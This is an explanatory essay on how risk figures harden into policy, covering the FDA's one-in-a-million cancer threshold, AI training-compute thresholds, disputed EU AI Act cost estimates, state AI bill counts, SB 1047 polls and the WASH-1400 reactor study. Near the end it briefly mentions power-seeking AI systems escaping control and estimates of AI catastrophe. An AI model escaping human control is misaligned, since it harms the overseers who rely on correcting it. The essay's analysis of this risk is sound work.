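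The models' answer is also higher than the 5% that AI Impacts reported as its main median in 2016, 2022 and 2023. It matches the slogan that campaigners took from the 2022 question about control, and the figure of 10% or more that people such as Hubinger give in interviews and posts. The match may be a coincidence, but the slogan has probably appeared on many more web pages than the survey questions have.

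## How a provisional figure becomes a fixed threshold

Unlike a survey figure, a threshold that loses its caveats can cost people money as well as mislead them, because regulators enforce it. Inspectors need a cutoff to know which cases a rule covers, so somebody offers a rough figure that suits the problem at hand. Officials who write the next rule need a cutoff too, and a number already in force is easier to defend than a new one. After a few rounds of copying, the people who apply the figure may know only that other agencies use it.

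### One in a million

American regulators have applied a one-in-a-million lifetime cancer risk to food, pesticides and polluted land. The figure began as an answer to a legal problem about meat. A 1958 law, the Delaney Clause, banned food additives that cause cancer in people or animals. In the 1960s Congress made an exception for drugs given to farm animals if inspectors could find "no residue" in the food. The exception covered diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic hormone that made cattle grow faster. In 1970 researchers linked DES to cancer in young women whose mothers had taken it during pregnancy.

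In practice, "no residue" meant no residue that the available test could detect. Joseph Rodricks, who worked on the problem as a scientist at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), recalls in *When Risk Assessment Came to Washington* (2019) that a strong carcinogen could be legal at a higher level than a weak one simply because the strong one was harder to detect. He and the FDA's chief lawyer, Peter Barton Hutt, wanted the limit to depend on the danger, so someone had to decide how much risk to allow.

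Nathan Mantel and William Bryan of the National Cancer Institute had already published a figure in 1961, as part of a method for working out safe doses from animal tests. The method needed a definition of "safe", and they chose a risk of 1 in 100 million. The sentence that sets the figure, quoted in *Excerpt — Mantel & Bryan (1961)*, gives no derivation. According to the toxicology consultant Kathryn Kelly (1991) in *The Myth of 10-6 as a Definition of Acceptable Risk*, Mantel later explained, "We just pulled it out of a hat."

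No affordable experiment can detect risks this small. Suppose a dose gives cancer to 1 in 10 laboratory animals. If risk falls in proportion to dose, as the FDA later assumed, a dose 100,000 times smaller carries a risk of 1 in a million, and a dose 10 million times smaller carries a risk of 1 in 100 million. Raising the threshold from 1 in 100 million to 1 in a million therefore allows 100 times as much of the drug in meat.

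In 1973 the FDA proposed a risk level of 1 in 100 million, which it called "arbitrary but conservative", and its 1977 rule changed the figure to 1 in 1 million. *The DES "Sensitivity of the Method" rulemakings, 1973 → 1977 → 1979*, a research note that quotes the official notices, gives the reasons the agency published in 1979. The FDA had found the stricter figure "unduly limiting" for little gain in public health. It wanted the highest risk that would not significantly increase human cancer, so that people could go on using the drugs and additives. Outsiders had suggested figures from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 100 million. The agency found it hard to choose between 1 in 1 million and 1 in 10,000, and took the more cautious one. Rodricks calls this a policy choice, not a scientific one.

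### How the figure spread

In 1991 Kelly asked the White House, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the FDA, Greenpeace, two former heads of the EPA and many others where the number had come from. No official at any agency that used the figure knew its basis, and someone at a federal agency told her, "You really shouldn't be asking these questions." Some people she asked guessed that it came from the chance of being hit by lightning, or from pesticide law.

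Kelly argues that the figure changed its meaning as it spread. The FDA had used it for a risk too small to bother regulating, but later officials treated it as the largest risk they should accept. She compares this to an agency counting any car moving at less than one mile per hour as stopped, and other people then making one mile per hour the speed limit. A former FDA lawyer thought officials had repeated the number so often that it came to look like firm policy. Ochert (2000) reports in *It's a question of balance* that around 1990 Congress considered a law that would have closed any factory that added a one-in-a-million lifetime risk of cancer. For comparison, Ochert puts the chance of an aeroplane landing on your head at four in a million.

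Officials also had a reason to copy one another. Rodricks recalls that EPA scientists in the late 1970s worried that agencies would all be less credible if they calculated cancer risks in different ways. Their concern was methods of calculation, but the same worry makes a shared threshold attractive.

Kelly's account is a little too simple. She reports that only two people commented on the FDA's proposal, but the FDA's 1979 notice mentions "many comments" that the original figure was too cautious. The same notice already discusses one in a million as an "acceptable" level of risk, so the change of meaning seems to have begun within the FDA itself. Mantel and Bryan's figure can fairly be called arbitrary. The FDA did give reasons for choosing a number near one in a million, but none that would favour one in a million over one in 500,000.

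The written rules also allowed risks above one in a million. According to the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, the EPA decided after a 1987 court decision on air pollution that a lifetime cancer risk of 1 in 10,000 might be acceptable for the most exposed person. It aimed for no more than one in a million for as many people as possible. The 1990 rules for cleaning up hazardous waste sites gave the same two numbers as a range, with one in a million as a "point of departure". Kelly cites a study of 132 federal decisions which found that regulators in practice accepted about 1 in 10,000. She complains that local officials often treated the starting point as the goal, and so spent large sums removing risks that other programmes ignored.

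Officials compare the threshold with risk estimates that are much less exact. Rodricks describes several statistical models from the 1970s that fitted the animal data equally well but predicted very different risks at low doses. Suppose one model puts the risk from a polluted site at 1 in 3 million and another puts it at 1 in 30,000. The site passes under the first and fails under the second, so the choice of model decides whether anyone has to clean it up.

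A threshold that was first chosen with little justification isn't necessarily wrong. Shrader-Frechette (2024), in *Finkel Johnson and empirical elicitations of risk magnitudes*, argues that two other researchers' work on how people judge risks supports treating a one-in-a-million risk as too small to regulate. If she is right, the figure now has a justification that Mantel and Bryan never gave it.

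### Counting operations

AI law also uses round numbers as thresholds for training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU's threshold is 10^25 operations. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100, a chip widely used for AI, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. At that rate, 10,000 of them would reach the EU's threshold in a little over five weeks and 10^26 operations in about a year.

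The higher figure comes from President Biden's October 2023 executive order, which told companies to notify the government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations and to share safety test results. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California's SB 53, passed later that year, uses the same number. No known model had crossed that threshold when *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) came out in February 2025.

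Neither number marks a point at which models become dangerous. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of questions and answers, says that the EU threshold is meant to identify the most advanced models, and that training one at that level cost tens of millions of euros. It also says that some models below the threshold may pose "systemic" risks (risks of large-scale harm), for example because many people use them.

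The law allows for this uncertainty. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, officials presume that a model above the 10^25 threshold has "high impact capabilities", and its developer must then test it, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. The Commission can also place a model below the threshold in the same category. It must change the threshold when technical progress makes this necessary, and can do so through a delegated act, without reopening the whole law. The threshold was still 10^25 on 27 July 2026. Amendments that took effect that day postponed many of the Act's other duties but left those for the largest models on schedule, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

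A fixed compute threshold soon stops identifying the most advanced models. Heim and Koessler found that training compute had grown about fourfold a year since 2010. At that pace, if the most advanced models used 10^25 operations, their successors would use 10^26 about 20 months later. Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* reports an Austrian regulator's estimate that Meta's Llama 3 405B, which anyone can download, took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train.

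### What has weakened the link

Legislators chose compute because models trained with more of it had generally been more capable. That relationship no longer holds so well for the leading models. OpenAI's GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, such as coding, but GPT-5 probably took less compute to train, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). This is an outside estimate, because OpenAI doesn't publish the figures. If GPT-5 had followed the pattern of earlier versions, it would have needed about 10^27 operations for the first stage of training alone, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

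In that first stage, pre-training, a model learns from a huge body of text. Post-training then improves its answers, and until recently it used about a hundredth as much compute. Around September 2024 developers found ways to make post-training far more productive. In Epoch AI's rough illustration, a developer that might have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could use the new methods to reach the same performance with $20 million and $2 million. The total falls from $202 million to $22 million, and a regulator who counts operations would count about a ninth as many.

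A better model can therefore have a lower compute count, so ranking models by compute can put them in the wrong order. This doesn't mean that GPT-5 fell below either legal line. Epoch AI also notes that most of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute, while some much larger models, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, didn't clearly beat their rivals. It expected the break to be temporary and predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5.

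Developers and regulators also have to agree on which computation to count. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training, partly because post-training usually added only about 1%. The EU's text suggests counting both pre-training and post-training. The two methods nearly always gave the same answer when post-training was that small. But a model with 9 × 10^24 operations of pre-training and 2 × 10^24 of post-training is below the EU threshold by the first method and above it by the second.

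A company can also use a large model to train a small one, a process called distillation. If the large model took 4 × 10^25 operations and the small one took another 10^24, the small one's total is either 10^24 or 4.1 × 10^25, depending on whether the large model's compute counts. The Commission's 2025 guidelines require developers to include it, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). That makes evasion harder, but the small model's figure now partly describes the large model.

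### The case for a conventional line

People who defend compute thresholds mostly accept these criticisms. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls training compute "only a very imperfect proxy for risk" and supports using it anyway. Heim and Koessler think compute is the best first filter available. A developer can estimate it before training starts, when nobody can yet test the model. It is easy to calculate, and a cloud provider can check it without seeing the developer's secrets. Because compute costs money, the rule also doesn't affect small firms.

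These advantages matter for a filter because its mistakes do limited harm. The developer of a harmless model above the threshold has to run some unnecessary tests, and the Commission can still step in if a dangerous model falls below it. Heim and Koessler would not let the threshold make the final decision about a model's safeguards, because testing what the model can do gives better evidence. They also note that it is uncertain whether the threshold should rise or fall. More efficient training lets developers build a given model with less compute, which is a reason to lower it, but cheaper computing brings more small firms over it, which is a reason to raise it.

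Many good rules use partly arbitrary cutoffs like this one. Officials need a voting age they can check, and 18 works about as well as 17 or 19, even though people don't suddenly gain political judgment on their eighteenth birthday.

A reviewer can tell a working convention from false precision by asking which claims people would have to withdraw if the threshold had been set at another value that the original reasons also allowed. If the EU had chosen 2 × 10^25 operations, a different list of companies would have had to report to the Commission, but the Commission would not have to change any belief about how dangerous a model is, so it is using the number as a convention. A developer that calls its model safe because it took 9 × 10^24 operations to train is treating the threshold as a measurement, since its argument would fail if the line had been 5 × 10^24. An official who tells residents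 that their land is unsafe because the estimated cancer risk is two in a million is making the same mistake, and would have to withdraw the claim if the FDA had chosen 1 in 100,000 in 1977.

People also need to remember that a convention can change. The FDA's reasons for using one in a million had been in print since 1979, but twelve years later none of the officials Kelly asked could tell her what they were. An agency that borrows a number can guard against this by repeating the reasons in its own rule and setting a date to reconsider them. The EU's law requires the Commission to update its threshold "when necessary", but sets no date for reconsidering it.

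## Rival estimates in fights over AI regulation

The EU's AI Act, the law that contains the 10^25 threshold, also sets rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as software that decides which students get into a school. When the European Commission proposed the law in April 2021, companies wanted to know what these rules would cost them. By September there were two estimates for 2021 to 2025, about €31 billion and about €2.4 billion, both from the same study.

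### Two totals from one study

The Commission paid for *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, and CEPS, a Brussels think tank, led it. In it, Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021) imagined an average AI system worth €170,000 and listed the work the rules would require each year, such as checking training data and keeping records. They estimated the staff time at 20,581.5 minutes, or 343 hours, and priced it at €32 an hour. With €500 for data, €5,000 for security testing and €12,800 for part-time supervision, the total came to €29,276.80, or 17.22% of the system's value.

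Companies commented on these estimates at a workshop and in a questionnaire, but none had yet followed the rules, so nobody could know the cost to a hundredth of a percent. The list also includes extra legal advice, but the total includes no money for it. The percentage also depends heavily on the assumed value of the system. If the same work were enough for a system worth €1.7 million, the cost would be 1.7% of its value.

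Renda and colleagues then applied the 17.22% to a forecast of AI investment in the EU. The table totals their yearly figures and introduces their assumptions one at a time.

| Assumption | Cost in the EU, 2021–2025 |
|---|---|
| Every AI system must comply, and no company already does any of the work | €31.3 billion |
| Companies already do some of the work | €24.2 billion |
| Only 10% of AI systems are high-risk | €2.4 billion |
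| Companies also pay for official checks before selling a high-risk system | €4.4 billion |

All four rows use the higher of two market forecasts. With the lower one, the first total would be €13.6 billion and the third €1.0 billion.

In July 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, part of an American think tank that Tech Monitor describes as pro-industry, announced that the AI Act would cost the EU economy €31 billion over five years. Mueller's *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years* apparently used the assumptions in the first row. The Next Web's *Big tech tries to derail EU AI policy* (2021) advised readers to check who sits on such a think tank's board. That is sensible advice, but it wouldn't have revealed the problem, because the same total can be derived from tables the Commission paid for.

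CEPS answered two months later in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021). It objected that Mueller had applied the 17% to all AI investment, although the main rules cover only high-risk systems, and had ignored work that companies already do. The first objection matters much more, because going from all systems to one in ten cuts the total by 90%, while counting existing work cuts it by 23%.

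Mueller told Tech Monitor that the 10% was arbitrary, because sectors with high-risk uses make up as much as 35% of the European economy. But even by his own figure of 35%, his headline estimate of €31.3 billion would fall to about €11 billion. CEPS also replied that the law doesn't treat whole sectors as high-risk. In education, for example, it covers systems that assess students or control access, but not a school's timetabling software.

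CEPS had little evidence for 10% either. Its study described the actual share as "unknown", which Axel Voss (2022), a German member of the European Parliament, quoted in a critique of the Commission's assessment. The Commission expected between 5% and 15%, which would put the third row between €1.2 billion and €3.6 billion. Barczentewicz and Mueller later argued in *More Than Meets The AI* (2021) that the draft law defined AI so broadly that it would cover a lot of ordinary software. This was a better argument than the €31 billion estimate because it addressed the assumption that mattered most. Mueller had already made the same point in ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021).

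The two sides also disagreed about what companies would do without the law. The Commission said that companies already make their systems robust and accurate because customers expect it, so that expense shouldn't count as a cost of the law. Mueller replied that this would undermine the need for the law, and the Commission answered that people's rights and safety can't depend on companies' good will. Mueller had a point, because anyone who subtracts existing work from a law's costs should also subtract it from the benefits. If a company already tests its system properly, the testing rule adds little cost and little protection for its customers. The size of the subtraction was also a judgment. Renda and colleagues assumed that existing work could save a sector at most half the cost, and they estimated how close each sector was to that limit from the amount of data it handles.

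### €400,000 for a small firm

Mueller's report also claimed that a small business, with up to 50 employees or €10 million in turnover, could pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk product. CEPS replied that it had estimated €193,000 to €330,000 for setting up a quality management system (a company's documented procedures for checking its products) and getting one product approved, plus €71,400 a year to maintain the system. CEPS supposed that Mueller had added the €71,400 to the €330,000.

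The study does the same addition and gets €264,400 to €401,450 for the first year, but for a company with 100 employees and no quality management system. For 50 employees the range is €216,000 to €319,000, or €159,000 to €202,000 if the company already has such a system. Mueller therefore quoted the top of the range for a company twice the size he described, and CEPS's reply did not mention that its own study contained his total.

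The study took these costs from one expert, who, according to the Commission, had based them on medical devices. Commission officials said a company would have to start from nothing and pay the maximum only in a "truly exceptional case", since most already had quality systems. Mueller said that if so, the law would favour established firms over new ones. Legislators would need to know how many small AI companies lacked a quality system, but neither side had counted them.

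Both totals also leave out effects that could be larger than the paperwork. ITIF's *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (2021) excludes costs the Center considers unquantifiable, such as investors avoiding European start-ups. The CEPS study leaves out the cost of delays while companies wait for approval. Neither total subtracts any benefit from fewer faulty or discriminatory systems. The UK government's *Evidence to support the analysis of impacts for artificial intelligence governance* similarly criticizes the CEPS approach because compliance costs alone can't show how regulation affects competition, prices or consumers' trust. Haataja and Bryson's *What costs should we expect from the EU’s AI Act?* reviews both sides' figures for individual companies, but not for the whole economy.

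Nobody can compare either total with what companies paid under the high-risk rules between 2021 and 2025, because the rules weren't yet in force. The law required no spending on them in those years, though some companies will have spent money preparing. The amendments of July 2026 moved the rules' start dates to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review.

The numbers spread anyway. DataGuidance's *Study for European Commission estimates AI regulation compliance to cost 17%* had already turned the percentage into a share of "total AI investment costs" in its headline. Economedia's *A new European law on artificial intelligence could cost the EU* reported Mueller's 31 billion euros as 31 billion dollars, which made the cost about 15% smaller. ACT | The App Association (2025), an American trade group, cited the 17.22% in an argument about regulation in the United States.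 It said that the figure applied to systems "subject to regulation", but not that it assumed a company that wasn't already doing any of the required work.

### Savings from simpler rules

A government that wants to loosen its rules can count the costs it would remove as savings. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws that it said would save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. That total covers data and cybersecurity rules as well as AI. The AI proposal, which the Council of the EU has published, would expand real-world testing and give one office oversight of many systems built on general-purpose models.

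Before a requirement takes effect, the saving from cutting or delaying it is a forecast cost that companies will avoid or pay later, so the saving can't be more reliable than the forecast. The CEPS study put the cost of the high-risk rules at about €1.5 billion for 2025. DIGITALEUROPE, a technology trade association, puts the cost of complying with the AI Act at €3.3 billion a year, according to The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*. If the Commission postpones the work by 16 months, it can claim to have saved €2 billion at €1.5 billion a year, or €4.4 billion at €3.3 billion a year.

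Campaign groups such as European Digital Rights objected that the package would weaken people's protections. The €5 billion figure doesn't address that objection, because it covers only administrative costs and leaves out any harm the paperwork would have prevented.

### A thousand state bills

In the United States, opponents of state AI laws want Congress to override them, which lawyers call preemption. In May 2025, while Congress was considering a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, Frazier and Thierer argued for preemption in *1,000 AI Bills* (2025) on the grounds that state legislators had introduced 1,000 AI bills in just over four months. After the ban failed in July, Goodwin's *Federal AI Moratorium Out, State AI Regulation Gold Rush In* (2025) described all the bills in that count as "AI regulatory bills".

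In *Mythbusting the supposed 1,000+ AI state bills*, Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, estimates that about 40% of the bills aren't really about AI and that about 90% of the rest put no specific requirements on AI developers. That leaves about 60 of the 1,000. He adds that about 80% of state bills never become law, which would leave 12. These shares are rough, and Adler concludes that perhaps 40 proposals a year matter for the most advanced AI and that most of those will fail.

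Counts of AI bills and laws vary widely with the definitions used. Brookings' *How different states are approaching AI* found 260 measures in the 2025 session, 22 of which had passed by late June. The ACLU (2026) analysed 1,804 bills, but it included Congress and went back to 2023. Consumer Federation of America (2025), which disputes the alarm about state bills, gives 219 signed into law by September. That is more than the 136 that the tracking service MultiState.ai counted for all of 2025, so the two must cover different laws or different years.

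MultiState.ai's count is the most useful because it tracks the same bills from introduction to enactment. *Patchwork or Consensus?* (Hayden, 2026) reports that state legislators introduced 1,136 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 136, of which 26 directly regulate AI companies. Hayden, who defends state laws, also found that 33 of the 276 AI laws enacted from 2023 to 2025 regulate developers or the businesses that use AI. Many of the others fund university courses, research or government projects. But the White House's AI adviser David Sacks cited 1,200 bills in arguing for a single national rule, and Crenshaw, writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, cited "over 1,100" as evidence of a growing patchwork of regulation.

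State laws may be expensive for companies even if the smaller number is accurate. One law in California can affect a company's products everywhere, and two laws that contradict each other could cause more trouble than 50 that agree. Companies also pay lawyers to track bills that fail. Adler asked critics to identify the contradictions, which would be much better evidence than a count.

### What state laws would cost

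Opponents of state regulation have published cost estimates from about one extra employee to hundreds of billions of dollars. New York's RAISE Act requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours. In *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, an analyst at AEI, a conservative think tank, describes asking leading language models to read the act and estimate how many hours of work it would create for one company. Their first-year estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours. The analyst had already tried this method on three other bills and got first-year figures similar to official projections, but those projections were forecasts too.

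At $200 an hour, 2,810 hours would cost $562,000, or about 0.6% of a $100 million training budget. The analyst still warns that supporters of such laws play down the cost, and the range could be too low if lawyers have to argue about what the act means. But the estimate is weak evidence that the act would cripple a large developer.

Economic models give much larger numbers because they are meant to include lost growth. Crenshaw cites a projection by the Common Sense Institute that Colorado's 2024 AI law would reduce the state's employment by 40,000 jobs and its output by $7 billion. The James Madison Institute estimates that "stringent AI regulations" could cost Florida $38 billion a year for a decade, or roughly 2% of its economy. The institute's estimate is for a hypothetical set of rules, partly from other states, so it can't show what any actual bill would do.

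In late 2025, as members of Congress considered using a defence bill to override state AI laws, the trade association CCIA claimed that doing so would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion. CFO Dive reported this as a saving through 2035 and mentioned that CCIA lobbies for Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google. But only $39 billion is lower government spending. The other $561 billion is extra tax revenue from the faster growth that CCIA expects. If the federal government collects about 18 cents of each extra dollar of output, the economy would have to produce about $3.1 trillion more over the decade to raise that revenue. Almost the whole figure therefore depends on how much state laws would slow AI, which the two sides dispute.

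### Polls on California's SB 1047

Supporters of regulation often cite polls, and they too have chosen convenient questions. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have required developers of the largest AI models to write safety plans and allowed the state to sue them over serious harm. Pollsters asked Californians about it several times in three months.

| Poll (2024) | Who ran it | Support | Oppose |
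|---|---|---|---|
| 9 July | AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation | 59% | 20% |
| Early August | AI Policy Institute | 65% | 25% |
| 9–12 August | Bold Decision, in a poll promoted by the California Chamber of Commerce | 28% | 46% |
| 13–14 September | AI Policy Institute, with a sceptic of the bill | 62% | 25% |

Question wording probably explains why support for the California AI bill appeared to collapse in early August and recover by September. *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024) asked about a bill that would make "small startup companies" pay tens of millions of dollars in fines if they disobeyed "state bureaucrats". The question did not mention safety, and The American Prospect pointed out that the bill applied only to developers who spent more than $100 million on training a model. An earlier question included the unsourced claim that AI could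 create up to 11 million new jobs in California within five years. The state has about 18 million jobs, so employment would have to rise by about 60%.

Rosenblatt reports a margin of error of 3.09 percentage points, but that margin doesn't include the effect of the question itself, which may have moved the answers by 30 points.

The July poll, AI Policy Institute's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024), was fairer because it gave arguments from both sides, including the worry that the bill would hurt small developers. But its questions about separate parts of the bill mentioned benefits and no costs. For example, 74% supported safety measures "to prevent hazardous capabilities and risks to public safety", which few people would say they opposed. The Future of Life Institute's *Poll Shows Broad Popularity of CA SB1047 to Regulate AI* (2024) called the 59% "broad and overwhelming support". In the same survey,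 only 47% said their representatives should vote for the bill, while 38% were unsure.

The bill's supporters could also quote higher numbers. A poll commissioned in May by the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a co-sponsor of the bill, found 77% support, and the AI Policy Institute found 70% in late August, according to The American Prospect. In its *Poll*, the institute had also used its 65% figure to argue against changes that Anthropic wanted.

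The September poll is the best evidence, because the two sides wrote it together. Daniel Colson, who runs the AI Policy Institute, agreed on the questions with Dean Ball, a researcher who was sceptical of regulation. The institute's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* gives the full wording of the main question, which weighed the danger of cyberattacks and biological weapons against the harm to open-source AI. Support was 62%, close to the institute's earlier results, so the wording of its earlier polls probably hadn't distorted those results much. But when a later question listed well-known people and groups on each side, supporters' lead shrank to 48% against 33%. Many respondents probably had no settled opinion about the bill before the pollster described it.

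Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill two weeks later, and there was no referendum to test the polls. Even a perfect poll would measure only whether people wanted the law, not whether it would prevent a catastrophe, which most respondents had no way to know. Politicians can easily blur this distinction. KQED quotes the California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who was promoting a different AI bill, saying that regulation was "polling at astronomical rates".

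Figures about harm need the same care. Hayden writes that a third of teenagers use chatbots daily and more than a third of American adults use them weekly for mental health issues. He sets these figures beside lawsuits over teenagers' deaths. The deaths are a good reason to investigate, but the percentages measure chatbot use, not how many people come to harm or how many a law would protect.

A total in dollars can be much larger than the losses a law would prevent. Suppose a campaign group reports that criminals used AI in frauds that cost $10 billion last year. If victims would have lost $8 billion of that to ordinary fraud anyway, AI added $2 billion. A law that prevented a tenth of the added losses would save $200 million a year, or 2% of the reported total. The group could quote the $10 billion accurately without giving either of the smaller figures.

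### Why the figures last

When one side publishes an estimate, the other side is under pressure to produce its own. If legislators hear only that a law will cost €31 billion, "we don't know" sounds like admitting that the figure is right. Critics of the estimate therefore do better to answer with €2.4 billion than to explain that nobody knows how many systems are high-risk. Both sides then have a number to defend and little reason to discuss the weakest assumption behind it.

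News deadlines also favour whoever publishes first. CNBC reported Mueller's total within about a day, before the Commission had responded, and ITIF's *Europe’s Proposed A.I. Law Could Cost Its Economy $36 Billion* (2021) reproduces CNBC's story. CEPS's correction took two months. The California Chamber's poll reached a Politico newsletter before the public could read the questions. Tech Monitor did much better by printing both sides' assumptions, including the 35% and the 10%, but it didn't explain what difference they made.

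The figures are also seldom tested against actual outcomes. The EU postponed its rules, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, and Congress rejected the moratorium. Neither Mueller nor CEPS had to withdraw a number over a failed forecast, and a trade group could still cite the 17.22% figure four years later.

Reporters could have tested the European figures by asking each side to recalculate its total with a different share of AI systems covered by the law. Mueller's total would have been €3.1 billion with 10% covered, and CEPS's would have been €8.5 billion with 35% covered. Mueller's think tank, which called the law ruinous, would then have had the lower estimate, and readers would have seen that the two sides disagreed mostly about how many systems the law would cover.

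## How reviewers find the judgment inside a risk model

Recalculating a €31 billion total with a different share of AI systems takes only a calculator, but checking a model with thousands of inputs takes far more work. The best-documented attempt comes from nuclear power. In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission recruited Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at MIT, to estimate how likely a major reactor accident was and how much harm it would do. Rasmussen's plan persuaded Stephen Hanauer, one of the commission's technical advisers, but Hanauer remained uneasy. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, he wondered, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?"

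### The Reactor Safety Study

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400, 1975) took 60 people three years and cost about $4 million. No commercial reactor of the type they studied had melted its core, so the team had no accidents to count. Instead, they divided the reactor into parts with failure records, such as pumps and valves. The study's event trees start from one failure, such as a burst pipe, and follow what happens next depending on whether each safety system works. Its fault trees start from a failed safety system and work back to the broken parts and human mistakes that could have caused it.

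The team put the chance of a core melt at 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, and said it could be five times higher or lower. The Executive Summary, which far more people read than the rest, included an estimate that with 100 reactors running, an accident killing 1,000 people was as likely as a meteor killing 1,000 people in an American city, about 1 in a million per year.

According to a footnote, the comparison counted only people who would die soon after the accident. For an accident with a one-in-a-million chance per reactor, the estimate of early deaths is below ten. But according to the same summary, that accident would also cause about 170 extra cancers a year, mostly over a few decades. If that rate lasted 30 years, about 5,000 people would get cancer.

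After critics attacked the study and Congressman Morris Udall complained about the summary, the NRC appointed seven reviewers in 1977, led by the physicist Harold Lewis and including past critics and defenders. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, praised the method and could not tell whether the core-melt estimate was too high or too low. But they were certain that its uncertainty range, a factor of 5, was too narrow, though they had no time to work out the right one.

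Their worst example concerned control rods, which stop the nuclear reaction when they slide into the core. The study needed the chance that three neighbouring rods would fail together, and a single rod failed about once in 10,000 tries. If rods fail independently, the chance that all three fail is 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴, or 10⁻¹². If one failure in a hundred disables all three, it is 10⁻² × 10⁻⁴, or 10⁻⁶. These answers differ by a factor of a million, and the team took their geometric mean:

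√(10⁻¹² × 10⁻⁶) = 10⁻⁹

The ordinary mean is about 5 × 10⁻⁷, 500 times higher. The team had no evidence favouring one average over the other, and Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness "boggles the mind". They would have preferred to carry both an upper and a lower limit through to the final result. The economist who cut an estimate of the risk of AI catastrophe from 18.7% to 1.6% also did so by switching to a different kind of average.

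A simple count of failures provided a check on the study's estimate. A test of a reactor in Germany, built to an American design, found that its shutdown system didn't work. That was one failure in 659 reactor-years, or about 0.0015 per reactor-year. If monthly tests leave a fault undiscovered for two weeks on average, the system is out of order for 0.0015 × 2/52 of the time, or about 6 parts in 100,000. This is roughly the chance that it would fail when needed, and is four to five times the study's estimate.

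The team had also analysed only two reactors in detail and applied the results to 98 others without adding any uncertainty for the differences between them. An automatic pump shutdown made one kind of core melt ten times less likely in a reactor the team had studied, but many of the others lacked this feature.

Some faults hardly mattered. The team fitted the same type of curve to nearly all its data, even where the fit was poor, but the reviewers thought this would rarely put an estimate off by more than a factor of two or three. The team also "smoothed" its results by adding to the probability of each accident category 10% of the probability of the categories next to it. This was wrong, but it raised the estimated risk, and the reviewers remarked that there would have been an outcry if it had lowered the estimate.

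The reviewers did not object to using judgment. They pointed out that racecourse betting odds are opinions and match race results remarkably well over the long run. They worried most about opinions on events that nobody had experienced, such as a reactor's main steel vessel bursting. But the study did not clearly label its numbers as measurements, model results or opinions, so readers couldn't tell which ones to worry about.

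### Partial withdrawal and return

In January 1979 the NRC accepted these findings. In a statement that its chairman, Joseph Hendrie (1979), sent to Congress, the NRC withdrew any past endorsement of the Executive Summary and said it no longer regarded the study's figure for overall accident risk as reliable. It also supported wider use of the method where the data were good enough. The Science News headline, *Reactor-Safety Study Discredited by NRC* (1979), went further than the statement.

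The NRC also told its staff to send the review to every known recipient of the study and to attach it to any new copies they gave out. This is a good remedy for citation drift, because readers who got the figure from the NRC would also get the objections to it.

The Electric Power Research Institute, the electricity industry's research body, thought the reviewers had gone too far. Its *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety* argues that the study underestimated the risk by less than a factor of 4, if at all, and probably overestimated it. If so, the true risk was no higher than the top of the study's own range.

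Two months after the NRC's statement, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. In *The Reactor Safety Study*, a short history published by the NRC, agency historian Thomas Wellock writes that WASH-1400 had identified small coolant leaks and operator error as significant contributors to meltdown risk, and that both played a part in the accident. The report's ranking of dangers had therefore been more useful than its estimate of the total risk. Official inquiries called for more of this kind of analysis, now known as probabilistic risk assessment.

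The NRC's policy statement, *Use of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Methods in Nuclear Regulatory Activities* (1995), calls for wider use of probabilistic risk assessment alongside the older rules, as far as the available techniques and data support it. The NRC had not revised the policy by 2021, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Perspective on NRC's PRA Policy Statement* (2021).

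Ziosi and colleagues cite proposals to adapt risk management methods from nuclear power and aviation to AI. An AI version would also need data. Nuclear engineers can look up how often a valve sticks, but nobody has a comparable record of how often a power-seeking AI system escapes control.

### Moving one input, then all of them

Lewis and colleagues also wanted the NRC to run a sensitivity analysis on the part of the model that estimated harm from a release. Sensitivity analysis measures how much a model's output changes when its inputs or assumptions do. The simplest kind changes one input at a time.

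Carlsmith's estimate, for example, multiplies six premises to reach about 5.1%. Raising or lowering one of his 40% premises by ten percentage points changes the total by a quarter, to 6.4% or 3.9%. The same change to the 80% premise moves the total by an eighth, to 5.8% or 4.5%. In a product, an input's effect depends on its proportional change, and ten points is a larger proportion of 40% than of 80%. A reviewer with limited time should therefore ask about the 40% premises before the 80% one.

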